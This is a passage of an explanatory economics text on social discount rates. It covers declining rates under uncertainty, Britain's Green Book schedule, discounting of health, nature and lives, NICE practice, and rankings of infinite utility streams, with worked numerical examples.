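| Years | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Expected factor | Average rate | Forward rate |
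|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.223 | 0.482 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.0000003 | 0.025 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The average rate is the single constant rate that gives the expected discount factor over the whole period. The forward rate is the rate at which the expected discount factor is shrinking at a given date. The average rate falls more slowly because it is the mean of all the forward rates up to that date.

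The two possible rates stay fixed in this example, but their shares of the expected value change. The 5% case supplies 40% of the value after ten years but only 2% after a hundred, and from then on the expected value shrinks at about 1% a year. For a long wait of t years, the average rate is roughly the lowest possible rate plus ln(1/p)/t, where p is the chance that the lowest rate is the true one. An unlikely low rate therefore takes longer to make up most of the expected value. If the 1% rate had only a one in ten chance of being true, the average rate would be 3.15% at 100 years and 1.8% at 300.

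The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998, and concluded that the far future should have the lowest possible rate. In 2001 he applied it to a survey in which about 2,160 economists had each named a rate for projects to limit climate change. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Weitzman fitted a gamma distribution, a bell shape with a long right-hand tail, to these answers. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected factor is then

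(1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

and the forward rate is μ/(1 + tσ²/μ). It starts at 4%, falls to 1.2% after 100 years and reaches 0.5% after 300. A unit due in a century is worth 0.123, compared with 0.018 at a constant 4%.

Peter Sozou, also writing in 1998, applied the same mathematics to a danger instead of an interest rate. The blackbird waiting for raspberries discounts exponentially if it knows the daily chance that crows will strip the bush. Sozou considered an animal that doesn't know this hazard. If its possible values follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward lasts t days is

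∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where λ is the true hazard. This is the hyperbolic formula that psychologists fit to people's choices, and it is also Weitzman's formula in the case where the standard deviation equals the mean. With an average hazard of 10% a day, the berries have a 25% chance of lasting 30 days. A known hazard of 10% would give them only 5%.

### The opposite answer from future values

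In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation makes the rate rise over time. Suppose a project costs 1 today and pays 20 in 100 years, and the rate is again 1% or 5%. The expected present value of the payoff is 20 × 0.187, or 3.7, so the project looks well worth its cost. But the planner could instead calculate what the 1 would grow to over the century if invested elsewhere. It grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 148 at 5%, an average of 76, so the project's payoff of 20 looks poor. The rate that turns 1 into 76 over a century is 4.3%, and for longer periods it climbs towards 5%. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

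Gollier and Weitzman settled the question in a joint paper in 2010. Both calculations average sums of money across a world with a 1% rate and a world with a 5% rate, as if an extra unit did equal good in each. If utility is logarithmic and people choose their saving to suit the rate, consumption after a century is about 55 times as high in the 5% world as in the 1% world, so an extra unit does about one fifty-fifth as much good there.

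With these weights, the average return on the alternative investment falls from 76 to 5.3. The required payoff under the present-value method is also 5.3 (1/0.187), so the project now passes under both methods. With other utility functions, people's consumption today also depends on which rate holds, so the present-value calculation no longer weights the two worlds equally. The two methods still agree, and the average rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

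### How long a low rate lasts

The argument so far assumes that the unknown rate stays the same over time. Suppose instead that the rate were drawn at random each year, with equal chances of 1% and 5%. Each additional year would multiply the expected present value by 0.971, and the average rate would be 2.98% at every horizon. Justifying a declining rate therefore requires evidence that low rates tend to persist.

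Richard Newell and William Pizer studied American government bond rates from 1798 to 1999. In the model they preferred, each year's rate equals the previous year's plus a random change, so a fall can last for generations. Starting from 4%, the forward rate drops to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. The forward rate falls less if rates tend to return to a long-run average. The British Treasury took the slope of its 2003 schedule from this work. Freeman and Groom find this "somewhat incongruous" because the Treasury derives the rest of its rate from welfare, while the slope comes from American market rates.

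House prices provide evidence about longer periods than most bonds cover. In Britain and Singapore, many buyers own a home on a lease of 99 to 999 years, while others buy the freehold and own it for ever. The gap between the two prices is what buyers will pay today for all the rent after the lease ends. If rents grow at g and buyers discount them at r, this gap is a fraction e^(−(r − g)T) of the freehold price for a lease of T years. For a 100-year lease, the gap would be only 0.7% if r exceeded g by 5 percentage points. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel (2015) found that 100-year leases sold for at least 10% less than otherwise identical freeholds, so r can exceed g by no more than 2.3 points. They concluded that buyers discount rents a century away at less than 2.6%.

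Leases also bring ground rents and disputes with landlords, which could lower their price. But leases of more than 700 years sold for about as much as freeholds, so these drawbacks probably explain little of the gap. Because rents are risky, a safe payment a century away should have an even lower rate. The study measures what private buyers will pay, but a government that bases its rate on welfare has to look at growth instead.

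Uncertain growth lowers a welfare-based rate in the same way as the risk of rare disasters. If yearly growth has mean m and standard deviation s, and each year is independent of the last, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = δ + ηm − ½η²s²

Freeman and Groom put s at 2.8% for British household spending since 1948. With η at 1.25, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.06 percentage points at every horizon. If one year's growth fixed the growth of every later year, the deduction would increase in proportion to the horizon and reach 6 points after a century. British growth is much closer to being independent from year to year, since the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

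They then tested several models on consumption per person from 1830 to 2025. The table shows the average rates for δ = 0.5% and η = 1.25.

| Assumption about growth | 1 year | 75 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is independent | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% |
| One year's growth affects the next | 2.73% | 2.71% | 2.71% |
| Permanent rate unknown, judged from the last 50 years | 2.58% | 2.01% | 1.30% |
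| Permanent rate unknown, judged from eras since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.61% | 1.27% |
| Permanent rate unknown, judged from 16-year blocks since 1831 | 1.91% | 1.43% | 0.90% |

The discount rate falls markedly over time only if the permanent growth rate is uncertain. Recent history makes that uncertainty reasonable. Consumption per person grew by 2.9% a year from 1976 to 2000 and by 0.8% a year from 2001 to 2025. Under the plain Ramsey rule, these growth rates give discount rates of 4.1% and 1.5%. The average discount rate over a century is 2.1% if each period is equally likely to be the permanent pattern, and 2.8% if the two alternate.

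The data can't settle which of these is right, because no era has yet been permanent. Growth averaged 0.4% a year between 1876 and 1925, then 1.6% over the next half-century. The results also depend on which futures a modeller treats as possibly permanent. One method classified the pandemic year of 2020 as a separate type of economy, and allowing that type to last forever made long-run rates implausibly negative. Freeman and Groom therefore left 2020 out of one version, and in their preferred version ruled out permanent growth below zero. That second choice matters a great deal because the lowest-growth scenario a modeller allows eventually determines the rate.

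### The British schedule

Under the old schedule described in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the rate fell from 3.5% to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75. Since 2018 the Treasury has also limited present-value calculations to 125 years. Freeman and Groom judged the official decline too steep because the rate in most of their own models, which they also started at 3.5%, fell only to between 2.75% and 3% after about a century. They recommend 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, with a fuller analysis of welfare beyond that. 80% of the 80 people who answered a survey question on the subject wanted the rate to vary with a project's length.

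These are forward rates, so each one applies only to its own years. To discount a unit due in 100 years, an analyst divides it by 1.03 thirty times, by 1.025 forty-five times and by 1.0225 twenty-five times. This gives 0.078, equivalent to an average rate of 2.6%. Mistakenly using 2.25% for the whole century would give 0.108. The old schedule gave 0.051, so the recommended one would increase the weight of a benefit a century away by about half.

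The University of York reported that the October Budget made other changes to the discount rate besides the 3%. But ministers did not adopt every recommendation in full, so 2.5% and 2.25% are best read as the reviewers' proposal, not as settled policy.

### Plans that later officials abandon

Strotz's proof that only a constant rate keeps plans stable seems to count against any falling schedule. In an example from Freeman and Groom, a government discounts at 2.5% for 30 years and at 2% afterwards, because it gives slightly less weight to the wellbeing of people alive now as they age but won't do the same to later generations. For £35 it can buy either £100 in 40 years or £125 in 50. The first is worth £38.67 today and the second £39.58, so it chooses the second. Thirty years later, the payoffs are only 10 and 20 years away, and officials who follow the same rule discount both at 2.5%. The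 £100 is now worth about £78 and the £125 about £76, and the people who will receive the money would rather have had the first project.

But changing a plan can be reasonable when the planner has learned something new. Suppose the planner who thinks the rate is 1% or 5% is offered 100 in 100 years or 130 in 110 years. The expected present values are 18.7 and 21.9, so she plans to take the 130. By the time the first payment falls due, a century of returns has shown her which rate is true. If it is 1%, the 130 is worth 118 and she keeps to the plan. If it is 5%, the 130 is worth only 79 and she takes the 100. She would have approved of that exception at the start and could have written it into the plan. In the £35 example, by contrast, officials reverse their decision after 30 years without having learned anything.

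In Sozou's model, an animal can learn about the hazard by waiting. A bird that expects a hazard of 10% a day and sees no crows for ten days should now expect 5%. It then gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.05t), the same weight its original plan implied. A bird that reset its estimate to 10% every morning would ignore what it had seen and keep changing its mind.

Whether the objection applies to the British schedule therefore depends on why the later rates are lower. Webb's proposed test of consistency rejects the schedule because officials restart it with each new appraisal. But if the later rates are lower because future growth is uncertain, restarting can be right. Thirty years of growth at 1.5% would be evidence against the feared slow-growth regime, and officials in 2056 would have grounds to begin again at 3%.

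If the rate declines because growth is forecast to fall, the lower rate belongs to particular calendar years. The slowdown that many survey respondents expect would cut the Ramsey rate by about 0.6 points. If they expected it in 2056, officials in 2046 should apply the lower rate after ten years. If the officials waited thirty years instead, they would reverse earlier decisions for no reason. Regular reviews can correct a schedule for news about growth, but if the rate declines because later generations are given a lower δ, reviews can't remove the disagreement between generations about whose wellbeing counts for less.

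### Groups whose members disagree

Even if every citizen discounts at a constant rate, a government that gives weight to all of them generally can't. Suppose a group has two members, one of whom discounts wellbeing at 1% and the other at 5%, and ranks shared benefits by adding up their valuations. The arithmetic is the same as the uncertain planner's. The group prefers a benefit of 130 in 110 years to one of 100 in 100 years. But if it weighs both members equally again in year 100, it values the 130 at an average of 98 and takes the 100, even though neither member has learned anything new. From a century away, the impatient member hardly cared about either benefit, so the patient member's preference decided the ranking. Once the benefits are close, the impatient member cares enough about them to change the result.

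Stéphane Zuber proved in 2011 that a group which respects unanimous preferences can have stationary preferences only if all its members share the same constant discount rate. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv (2015) proved that, when members' rates differ, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity is time inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. In an earlier experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose streams of payments for others who differed in patience. About three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

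Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal replied that these impossibility results assume the group starts afresh at every date with the same weights for its members. A group can be consistent without a dictator if it carries its original weights forward. In the example, the group would enter year 100 with the patient member holding 98% of the influence, as its first plan implied, and it would still choose the 130. Millner and Heal argue that restarting with the same weights is often hard to defend. But carrying the weights forward leaves the impatient member with almost no say, under an arrangement it agreed to a century earlier. In a country, the people bound by such an arrangement would not have agreed to it at all.

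The same question applies to Weitzman's survey. If the 2,160 economists were forecasting future returns, events will show who was right, and a government can revise its plans accordingly. Their disagreement would then exaggerate the uncertainty, because a large group's average forecast is usually better than a single member's. Freeman and Groom note that later work has questioned whether Weitzman should have given every answer equal weight. If the economists were instead expressing moral views about future people, events can't settle their disagreement. A government that averaged their discount factors would be acting as the group does, and would have to choose between restarting with equal weights and being bound by the old ones.

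## Can health, lives and nature be discounted like money?

Official discount rates apply to sums of money, but many public projects mainly produce other things. A vaccine gives people healthy years, a crash barrier prevents deaths, and a planting scheme grows a forest. An investor discounts future money because £1,000 today can earn interest. A healthy year can't be invested in this way, so the same reasoning does not carry over directly.

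In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calculated that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The two dates are 499 years apart, and 1.05^499 is about 37 billion, so an accident that killed one person next year would count as worse than one that killed everybody alive in 500 years, unless the population had more than quadrupled by then.

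York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists published in November 2026, points out that people can easily say whether they want £100 now or in five years, but that the same question about five years of health makes little sense. People can, however, compare whole lives, such as ten years at 80% of full health against five years at 100% followed by five at 30%. At any discount rate below 20%, the ten years at 80% are worth more.

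There may still be reasons to discount health. Greaves (2019) argues in *Discounting future health* that some discounting is appropriate, though not necessarily at the rate used for money. For example, a cure promised for 2056 may never arrive, and a person cured today can spend the years until then earning a living and looking after others.

### The case for one rate

A health service cannot store health, but it can save money and buy health with it later. Milton Weinstein and William Stason built on this in *Foundations of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Health and Medical Practices* (1977), arguing that analysts must discount health and money at the same rate because they measure health against money.

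Health economists count health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is 1 QALY, and a year in a state that people consider half as good is 0.5. Suppose an operation gives a patient one QALY straight away and costs £20,000, both now and in 40 years, after adjusting for inflation. Investing £5,050 today at 3.5% a year above inflation would pay for the operation in 40 years. Suppose a vaccine also costs £5,050 today and gives someone one QALY in 40 years. It costs the same as the investment and does the same good on the same date, so it must be an equally good use of money.

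If a £20,000 operation is as good a bargain in 40 years as it is today, the vaccine must be as good a bargain as today's operation. But to an analyst who doesn't discount health, the vaccine appears to cost £5,050 per QALY and the operation £20,000. Only discounting the later QALY at 3.5%, which reduces it to 0.25, makes the two costs equal.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a healthy year will still be worth £20,000 in 40 years. People who are much richer by then might be willing to pay twice as much.

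### The paradox of waiting

In *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983), Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin gave another argument for a single rate. If health is discounted at a lower rate than money, postponing a health programme always makes it look cheaper for the health it provides.

A programme that costs £1 million and gives people 40 QALYs costs £25,000 per QALY. If costs are discounted at 3.5% a year and health at 1.5%, as British officials have done, each year of delay to the programme multiplies the cost per QALY by 1.015/1.035, a fall of about 1.9%. The table uses the official discount factors in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), where the rates for both money and health fall slightly after year 30.

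| Delay | Cost today | QALYs, discounted | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000,000 | 40 | £25,000 |
| 10 years | £709,000 | 34.5 | £20,600 |
| 30 years | £356,000 | 25.6 | £13,900 |
| 50 years | £197,000 | 19.8 | £10,000 |

An official who looked for the lowest cost per QALY would never start, and nobody would get any healthier.

Part of the trouble is that the ratio is a poor guide to timing. If each QALY is worth £30,000, the programme has a net present value of £200,000 when it starts today. At the same two rates, its net present value peaks at £413,000 after a delay of 34 years and then declines, so a long delay is better than starting now, but an indefinite one is not. A programme whose benefits are worth more than about 2.3 times its costs should start at once, because a year's delay cuts the present value of its costs by 3.4% and that of its benefits by 1.5%.

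Many programmes also cannot be postponed. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics today, and an outbreak will be over long before a delayed campaign begins. In these cases the cost of starting in 2056 is irrelevant, and the official only has to compare the programme with other uses of the same money.

Other programmes can run every year. Screening this year's 60-year-olds does not prevent screening next year's, so postponing the programme for 34 years would mean giving up 34 worthwhile rounds of screening. Waiting also saves almost nothing if nurses' pay raises the programme's cost by 2% a year more than inflation.

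That leaves one-off projects that can wait and whose costs won't rise, such as replacing a town's lead pipes. Delaying such a project can be sensible if it is only just worth doing, as it would be for a business planning to sell something that is going up in price.

### A rising price does the work of a lower rate

Suppose the money value of a year in full health (one QALY) rises by 2% a year after inflation. A QALY worth £20,000 today will be worth £44,200 in 40 years, which has a present value of £11,150 when discounted at 3.5%. Discounting the QALY itself at 1.5% and then valuing it at £20,000 gives £11,030. The results are nearly the same because 1.035/1.02 is 1.0147, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1.5%. Broome makes the same point about wine, that a good whose price rises has a lower discount rate than money.

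It also shows where the single-rate argument goes wrong. The £20,000 operation is a better bargain in 40 years than today, because the patient will then get something worth £44,200. There is no reason to value the vaccine only as highly as today's operation.

The Ramsey rule suggests how fast the price of health should rise. If a healthy year adds the same wellbeing, v, whatever a person's income, its money value is the sum that would add as much wellbeing, v/u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from an extra pound. As people grow richer, u′(c) falls by ηg a year, so the money value of health rises at the same rate. Subtracting this growth from the discount rate for money, δ + ηg, leaves δ as the rate for health.

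With the δ of 0.5% that British officials use, one death next year outweighs 12 deaths in 500 years instead of 37 billion. Anyone who thinks the date of a death is irrelevant will still reject that, but the dispute is now only about pure time preference, not economic growth.

Whether health gains value this quickly is an empirical question. People with higher incomes may be willing to pay more for a healthy year, but by less than the formula implies. But higher income may also make life more enjoyable, in which case the value of an extra year should rise faster.

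### Forests and other scarce goods

For nature there is a further reason to expect rising prices, since the supply is often shrinking. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out the effect in *Discounting and Relative Prices* (2007). In their model, wellbeing depends on ordinary consumption C and an environmental good E. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can make up for the other. The money value of an extra unit of E is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ), so it rises each year by

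(g_C − g_E)/σ

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of consumption and the environmental good. The rate for money also changes a little, because the state of the environment affects how much good extra consumption does.

The table omits that adjustment. It shows how much a hectare of forest in 100 years counts compared with a hectare today, if consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the discount rate for money is a constant 3%.

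| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Forest area steady | Forest shrinking by 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.0 | 2.6 |

If the price stayed flat, the answer would be 0.05 in every case. With a σ of 0.5 and a shrinking forest, a future hectare counts for more than one today, even at an ordinary discount rate.

In *An Even Sterner Review* (2008), Sterner and Martin Persson added the rising relative price of environmental goods to Nordhaus's climate model. They found that this could justify emissions cuts about as deep as a low discount rate does. Their result depends heavily on their assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between environmental and other goods, is 0.5.

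Later evidence points to a higher σ. Moritz Drupp and colleagues pooled nearly 400 studies of what people would pay for ecosystem services such as clean rivers and woodland. Willingness to pay rose by roughly 0.6% to 0.8% for each 1% rise in income, which corresponds to a σ between about 1.3 and 1.7. Combined with the decline of ecosystems, this implies that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by roughly 2% a year. These figures are averages and mostly concern modest improvements or losses, so we can infer little from them about what people would pay to avoid losing the last forest in a region.

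In *Accounting for the Increasing Benefits from Scarce Ecosystems* (2024), Drupp and colleagues recommended that governments raise the values they give to nature instead of lowering the discount rate. In their example, rising incomes alone increase the present value of the world's ecosystem services by more than 130%, and also accounting for the decline of threatened species brings the increase to more than 180%.

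The British government had reached the same view on method in HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021), which rejected a special rate for the environment as an imprecise way to account for scarcity. One scheme may involve both pine plantation, which can be replanted, and irreplaceable ancient bog. A single environmental rate would treat them alike, but separate prices can reflect the difference. In Freeman and Groom's 2026 survey, 55% of the 73 people who answered a question about a special rate opposed one and 33% favoured it. None of the 11 invited experts who replied supported one, but 58% of respondents who found the survey through social media did.

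### Britain's separate rate for health

HM Treasury guidance from February 2026 sets a separate UK discount rate for health of 1.5%. This is the standard 3.5% rate without the 2% that accounts for rising incomes. The guidance leaves out that part on the grounds that an extra year of life does not bring less wellbeing when people are richer. The health rate falls to 1.286% after 30 years and 1.071% after 75.

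Using a lower discount rate for health requires officials to decide what counts as health. Guidance on grants for flood defences, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, applies the lower rate to risk to life, mental health, stress and the emergency services, and 3.5% to everything else. Experts who advised Freeman and Groom were unsure whether the lower rate was only for QALYs or also for health benefits already converted into money.

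If the analyst has already raised the money value of a healthy year by 2% annually, discounting it at 1.5% counts the effect of growth twice. A healthy year 30 years from now would then be worth 16% more than one today.

Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the health rate. Departments would instead convert each year's QALYs into money at that year's value, then discount the money like any other benefit. They called the existing method "not strictly incorrect" but thought it an unnecessary complication. They wrote that switching methods makes no material difference if the value of a QALY rises by 2% a year.

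That is true at the old standard rate of 3.5%. At the new rate of 3%, the outcome depends on the growth in value that officials choose. The next table shows the weight of a healthy year 30 years from now.

| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| Old health rate of 1.5% | 0.64 |
| 3%, value of a QALY constant | 0.41 |
| 3%, value rises by 1% a year | 0.56 |
| 3%, value rises by 1.5% a year | 0.64 |
| 3%, value rises by 2% a year | 0.75 |

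If a department stopped using a separate discount rate for health without raising the value of a QALY over time, it would cut the weight of distant health by more than a third. The experts consulted for the review worried about this because official schedules of future prices for health and nature mostly do not exist. Freeman and Groom therefore made such schedules a necessary condition for a single rate, and suggested raising the prices by about 2% a year in the meantime.

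Ministers did not accept every recommendation in the review, so it is safest to treat a single rate for health as the reviewers' advice unless the Treasury's updated guidance has adopted it.

### How NICE discounts medicines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service in England should pay for new medicines, usually discounts both costs and health at 3.5% rather than using the Treasury's health rate.

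This particularly disadvantages treatments that cost a lot upfront and work for a lifetime. Suppose a gene therapy costs £500,000 and gives a newborn an extra half a QALY every year for 60 years. Its cost per QALY is about £40,100 if the benefits are discounted at 3.5% a year, and about £25,400 at 1.5%. Since April 2026, NICE's usual upper limit for medicines has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the choice of rate could decide whether the child gets the therapy.

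NICE's committees may discount both costs and health at 1.5% if a treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very poor quality of life, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and is expected to benefit them for a very long time. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, which covers appraisals from 2007 to March 2026, found that committees accepted the lower rate only in exceptional cases, mostly for conditions that begin in childhood or early life, with strong evidence of lasting benefit. Committees refused it when the disease had already done permanent damage, when the long-term evidence was weak, or when a company wanted to discount health at a lower rate than costs.

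Members of Parliament have asked why NICE does not follow the Treasury on discounting. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that NICE considered the question in its 2022 methods review and decided to keep its approach. During that review, NICE accepted that there was evidence for a 1.5% discount rate, but said the change would have effects beyond its remit on policy and public spending. In November 2026, economists at York Health Economics Consortium were still unsure what principle NICE's rate was based on.

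One possible principle is that NICE's committees, which have to spend a limited budget, should value a QALY at the amount the health service will pay for one. That amount has not risen by 2% a year. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives the previous range, which NICE had used for about two decades, as £20,000 to £30,000. Growth of 2% a year for 20 years would have raised it by 49%, before any allowance for inflation. The actual cash increase was 25% at the lower end and 17% at the upper end, so the amount fell after inflation. If it stays constant after inflation from now on, NICE is right to discount health and costs at the same rate. If ministers plan to raise it steadily, health needs a lower discount rate or a value per QALY that rises over time.

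### Where prices stop working

This approach works only if money can make up for losing a little of the good, and for some goods it can't. People need a minimum of clean water and breathable air, for example, and no extra consumption compensates them for falling below it. As a good gets harder to replace, σ in Hoel and Sterner's formula approaches zero and the yearly rise in the good's price grows without limit. When σ is near zero, a small error in it changes the answer more than any plausible change in the discount rate.

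Lives raise a similar difficulty. Officials put a value on preventing a death by finding out what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 20,000 people would pay £100 to remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Hardly any of them would accept £2 million in return for certain death. Discounting the £2 million makes sense for a safety measure that slightly reduces risks for many people, but it doesn't justify a policy that will kill identifiable people later in exchange for money now.

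When a loss cannot be undone, a project that passes the NPV test may still be worth delaying, even if the good that would be lost has a price. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose draining a wetland for a port would bring in £20 million. The wetland is worth either £5 million or £30 million, with equal chance, and ecologists will know which in ten years. Draining it now has an expected net value of £2.5 million, so it passes the NPV test. If the government waits and the wetland turns out to be worth £5 million, it can build the port then and gain £15 million, or £11.2 million in present value at 3%. If the wetland turns out to be worth £30 million, the government keeps it. Waiting therefore has an expected present value of £5.6 million, more than twice that of building now.

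Analysts call this a real option. Freeman and Groom think the theoretical case for using the method on large projects is strong, and they understand that Dutch officials have applied it to Rotterdam harbour. The Green Book warns that guessing the probabilities can give a false impression of accuracy, though calculating an ordinary present value for uncertain benefits requires probabilities too. For a species nobody has studied, there may be no sensible probabilities to use in either method.

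A government can instead set a physical limit first and work out a price from it. The UK does this for greenhouse gases. Its values, published in 2021, reflect the country's net zero target, and HM Treasury cites them as a key example of better valuation. The central value for a tonne of carbon dioxide rises by 1.5% a year, from £280 if it is emitted in 2030 to £378 if it is emitted in 2050. At a 3% discount rate, the later tonne counts for 75% as much as the earlier one, compared with 55% if the price stayed constant.

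## When do very long futures have no usable discounted sum?

Comparing whole futures requires a total value for each, but without discounting, the total for an endless future is usually infinite, even if its first hundred generations have nothing. A government can set a limit on emissions without calculating such a total.

Tarsney doubts that such cases should influence policy much, because humanity will probably not last for ever. If humanity had a known end date, the plain sum would be finite. If it faced the same chance of extinction every year, the expected sum would be finite too, because the yearly chance of survival would act as a discount factor. But the risk might decline. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year in this century and halved in each later one, humanity would have an 82% chance of lasting for ever, and the expected sum would again be infinite.

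### Treating every generation alike

A planner who gives all generations equal weight usually wants a ranking of endless futures to meet two conditions. The first, anonymity, is that swapping the wellbeing of any two generations doesn't change a future's rank. The second, strong Pareto, is that one future ranks above another if it is better for some generation and worse for none. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no numerical score can meet both conditions if small changes in wellbeing must never make the score jump. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no score can meet both even if jumps are allowed.

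To see why, suppose each generation has its own fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction used. For any number p between 0 and 1, future A(p) gives a wellbeing of 1 to every generation whose fraction is below p, and 0 to the rest. Future B(p) is the same except that one of the generations with 0 gets 1. By strong Pareto, B(p) has a higher score than A(p), so there is a gap between the two scores.

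Now take a larger number, q. A(q) gives 1 to everyone who has it in A(p) and to infinitely many others. If those others include the generation that gained in B(p), A(q) is better than B(p) by strong Pareto. If they don't, swap that generation's 0 in A(q) with the 1 of one of the others. The swap leaves the score unchanged, and the swapped version is better than B(p) for many generations and worse for none. A(q) therefore scores higher than B(p) in both cases, so the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p. No two gaps overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

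A planner could still rank futures without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that one item can be chosen from each of infinitely many sets, without giving a rule for choosing. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved that the axiom is unavoidable here and that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to his first theorem but find that this doesn't affect his other results.

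Any rule a planner can write down must therefore leave some pairs of futures unranked or give up one of the conditions. Basu and Mitra, in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, found that a planner who accepts a weaker version of Pareto can score futures in several ways. One simple score is the wellbeing of the worst-off generation. It treats all generations alike, but an improvement for any other generation doesn't raise it.

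### Rules that leave some futures unranked

The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, compares running totals. One future is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. For example, the running total of 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, … is behind that of 1, 1, 1, … through the fourth generation and ahead from the fifth, so the criterion ranks the first future higher.

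The criterion gives no answer if two futures keep overtaking each other in running total. For example, postponing the future 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one generation and putting a generation with 0.4 in front gives 0.4, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The original's total is 0.6 higher after one generation and 0.4 lower after two, and the difference keeps alternating between these values forever.

Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, resolve many of these cases by bringing γ back temporarily. They discount both futures, subtract one total from the other, and let γ approach 1. In the limit every generation has the same weight. Comparing 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives a difference of

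1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ)

This difference is 0.53 when γ is 0.9 and tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so the future that starts with 1 is better by half a unit. If the postponed future starts with 0.4 instead of 0, the limit falls to 0.1, and if it starts with 0.5, the two futures are equally good. The same calculation shows why a fresh machine in the workshop example is worth 3.5 more than a worn one. With regular overhauls, the fresh machine earns 10, 3, 10, 3, … and the worn one earns 3, 10, 3, 10, …, so the difference is 7/(1 + γ), which tends to 3.5.

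Some theorists think that 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … should count as equal because every second generation does well in both, but this conflicts with other plausible conditions, including stationarity and strong Pareto. The second future is the first postponed by one generation. If that postponement makes no difference, then by stationarity postponing it again makes no difference either. But two postponements give 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is the first future without the first generation's 1, and strong Pareto ranks that lower.

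Jonsson and Voorneveld interpret the half unit as the loss from postponement. In their view, delaying a future by one generation loses its average wellbeing, and adding a new first generation with that average makes up for the delay. They prove that this principle, strong Pareto and one technical condition produce the limit rule for any two futures whose difference eventually repeats or has a finite sum. Jonsson's *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) gives a similar justification in planning problems with finitely many states and actions, the kind Blackwell studied.

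The limit rule can't rank every pair of futures. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a future whose discounted total keeps moving between 0.75 and 1 as γ approaches 1, so the rule can't rank it against a single benefit of 0.9. The rule also doesn't answer Arrow's worry about sacrifice. If one generation gives up 1,000 units of wellbeing so that every later generation gains 0.01, the gains exceed the loss after 100,000 generations, and the sacrifice counts as an improvement under both the overtaking criterion and the limit rule.

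### Discounting and a finite resource

With γ below 1, the discounted sum of bounded wellbeing is always finite, but the plan with the highest sum may leave later generations in poverty. The standard example is a model that Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal and Robert Solow developed in the 1970s. In it, a society makes goods from capital and a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. More capital lets it use less of the resource, but it always needs some.

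Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by 0.3%, that 1% more of the resource raises it by 0.1%, and that capital doesn't wear out. Output is 1 a year and capital starts at 5. People consume 0.9 a year and invest 0.1. As capital grows, they need less of the resource to keep output at 1. After 50 years capital has doubled, and they use an eighth as much of the resource as at first. Over an endless future they use only 25 times the initial annual rate, so a stock that would last 25 years at that rate can support the same consumption forever.

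The return on extra capital is 6% at first. It falls to 3% after 50 years and 1.5% after 150, and then keeps falling. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should grow while the return is above δ and shrink once it is below. A planner with a δ of 1.5% therefore doesn't choose the steady path. On the plan with the highest discounted sum, consumption rises for a while and then declines towards zero. If η is 1.25, the decline settles at about 0.2% a year, which halves consumption every 335 years. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, consumption takes about 5,000 years to halve.

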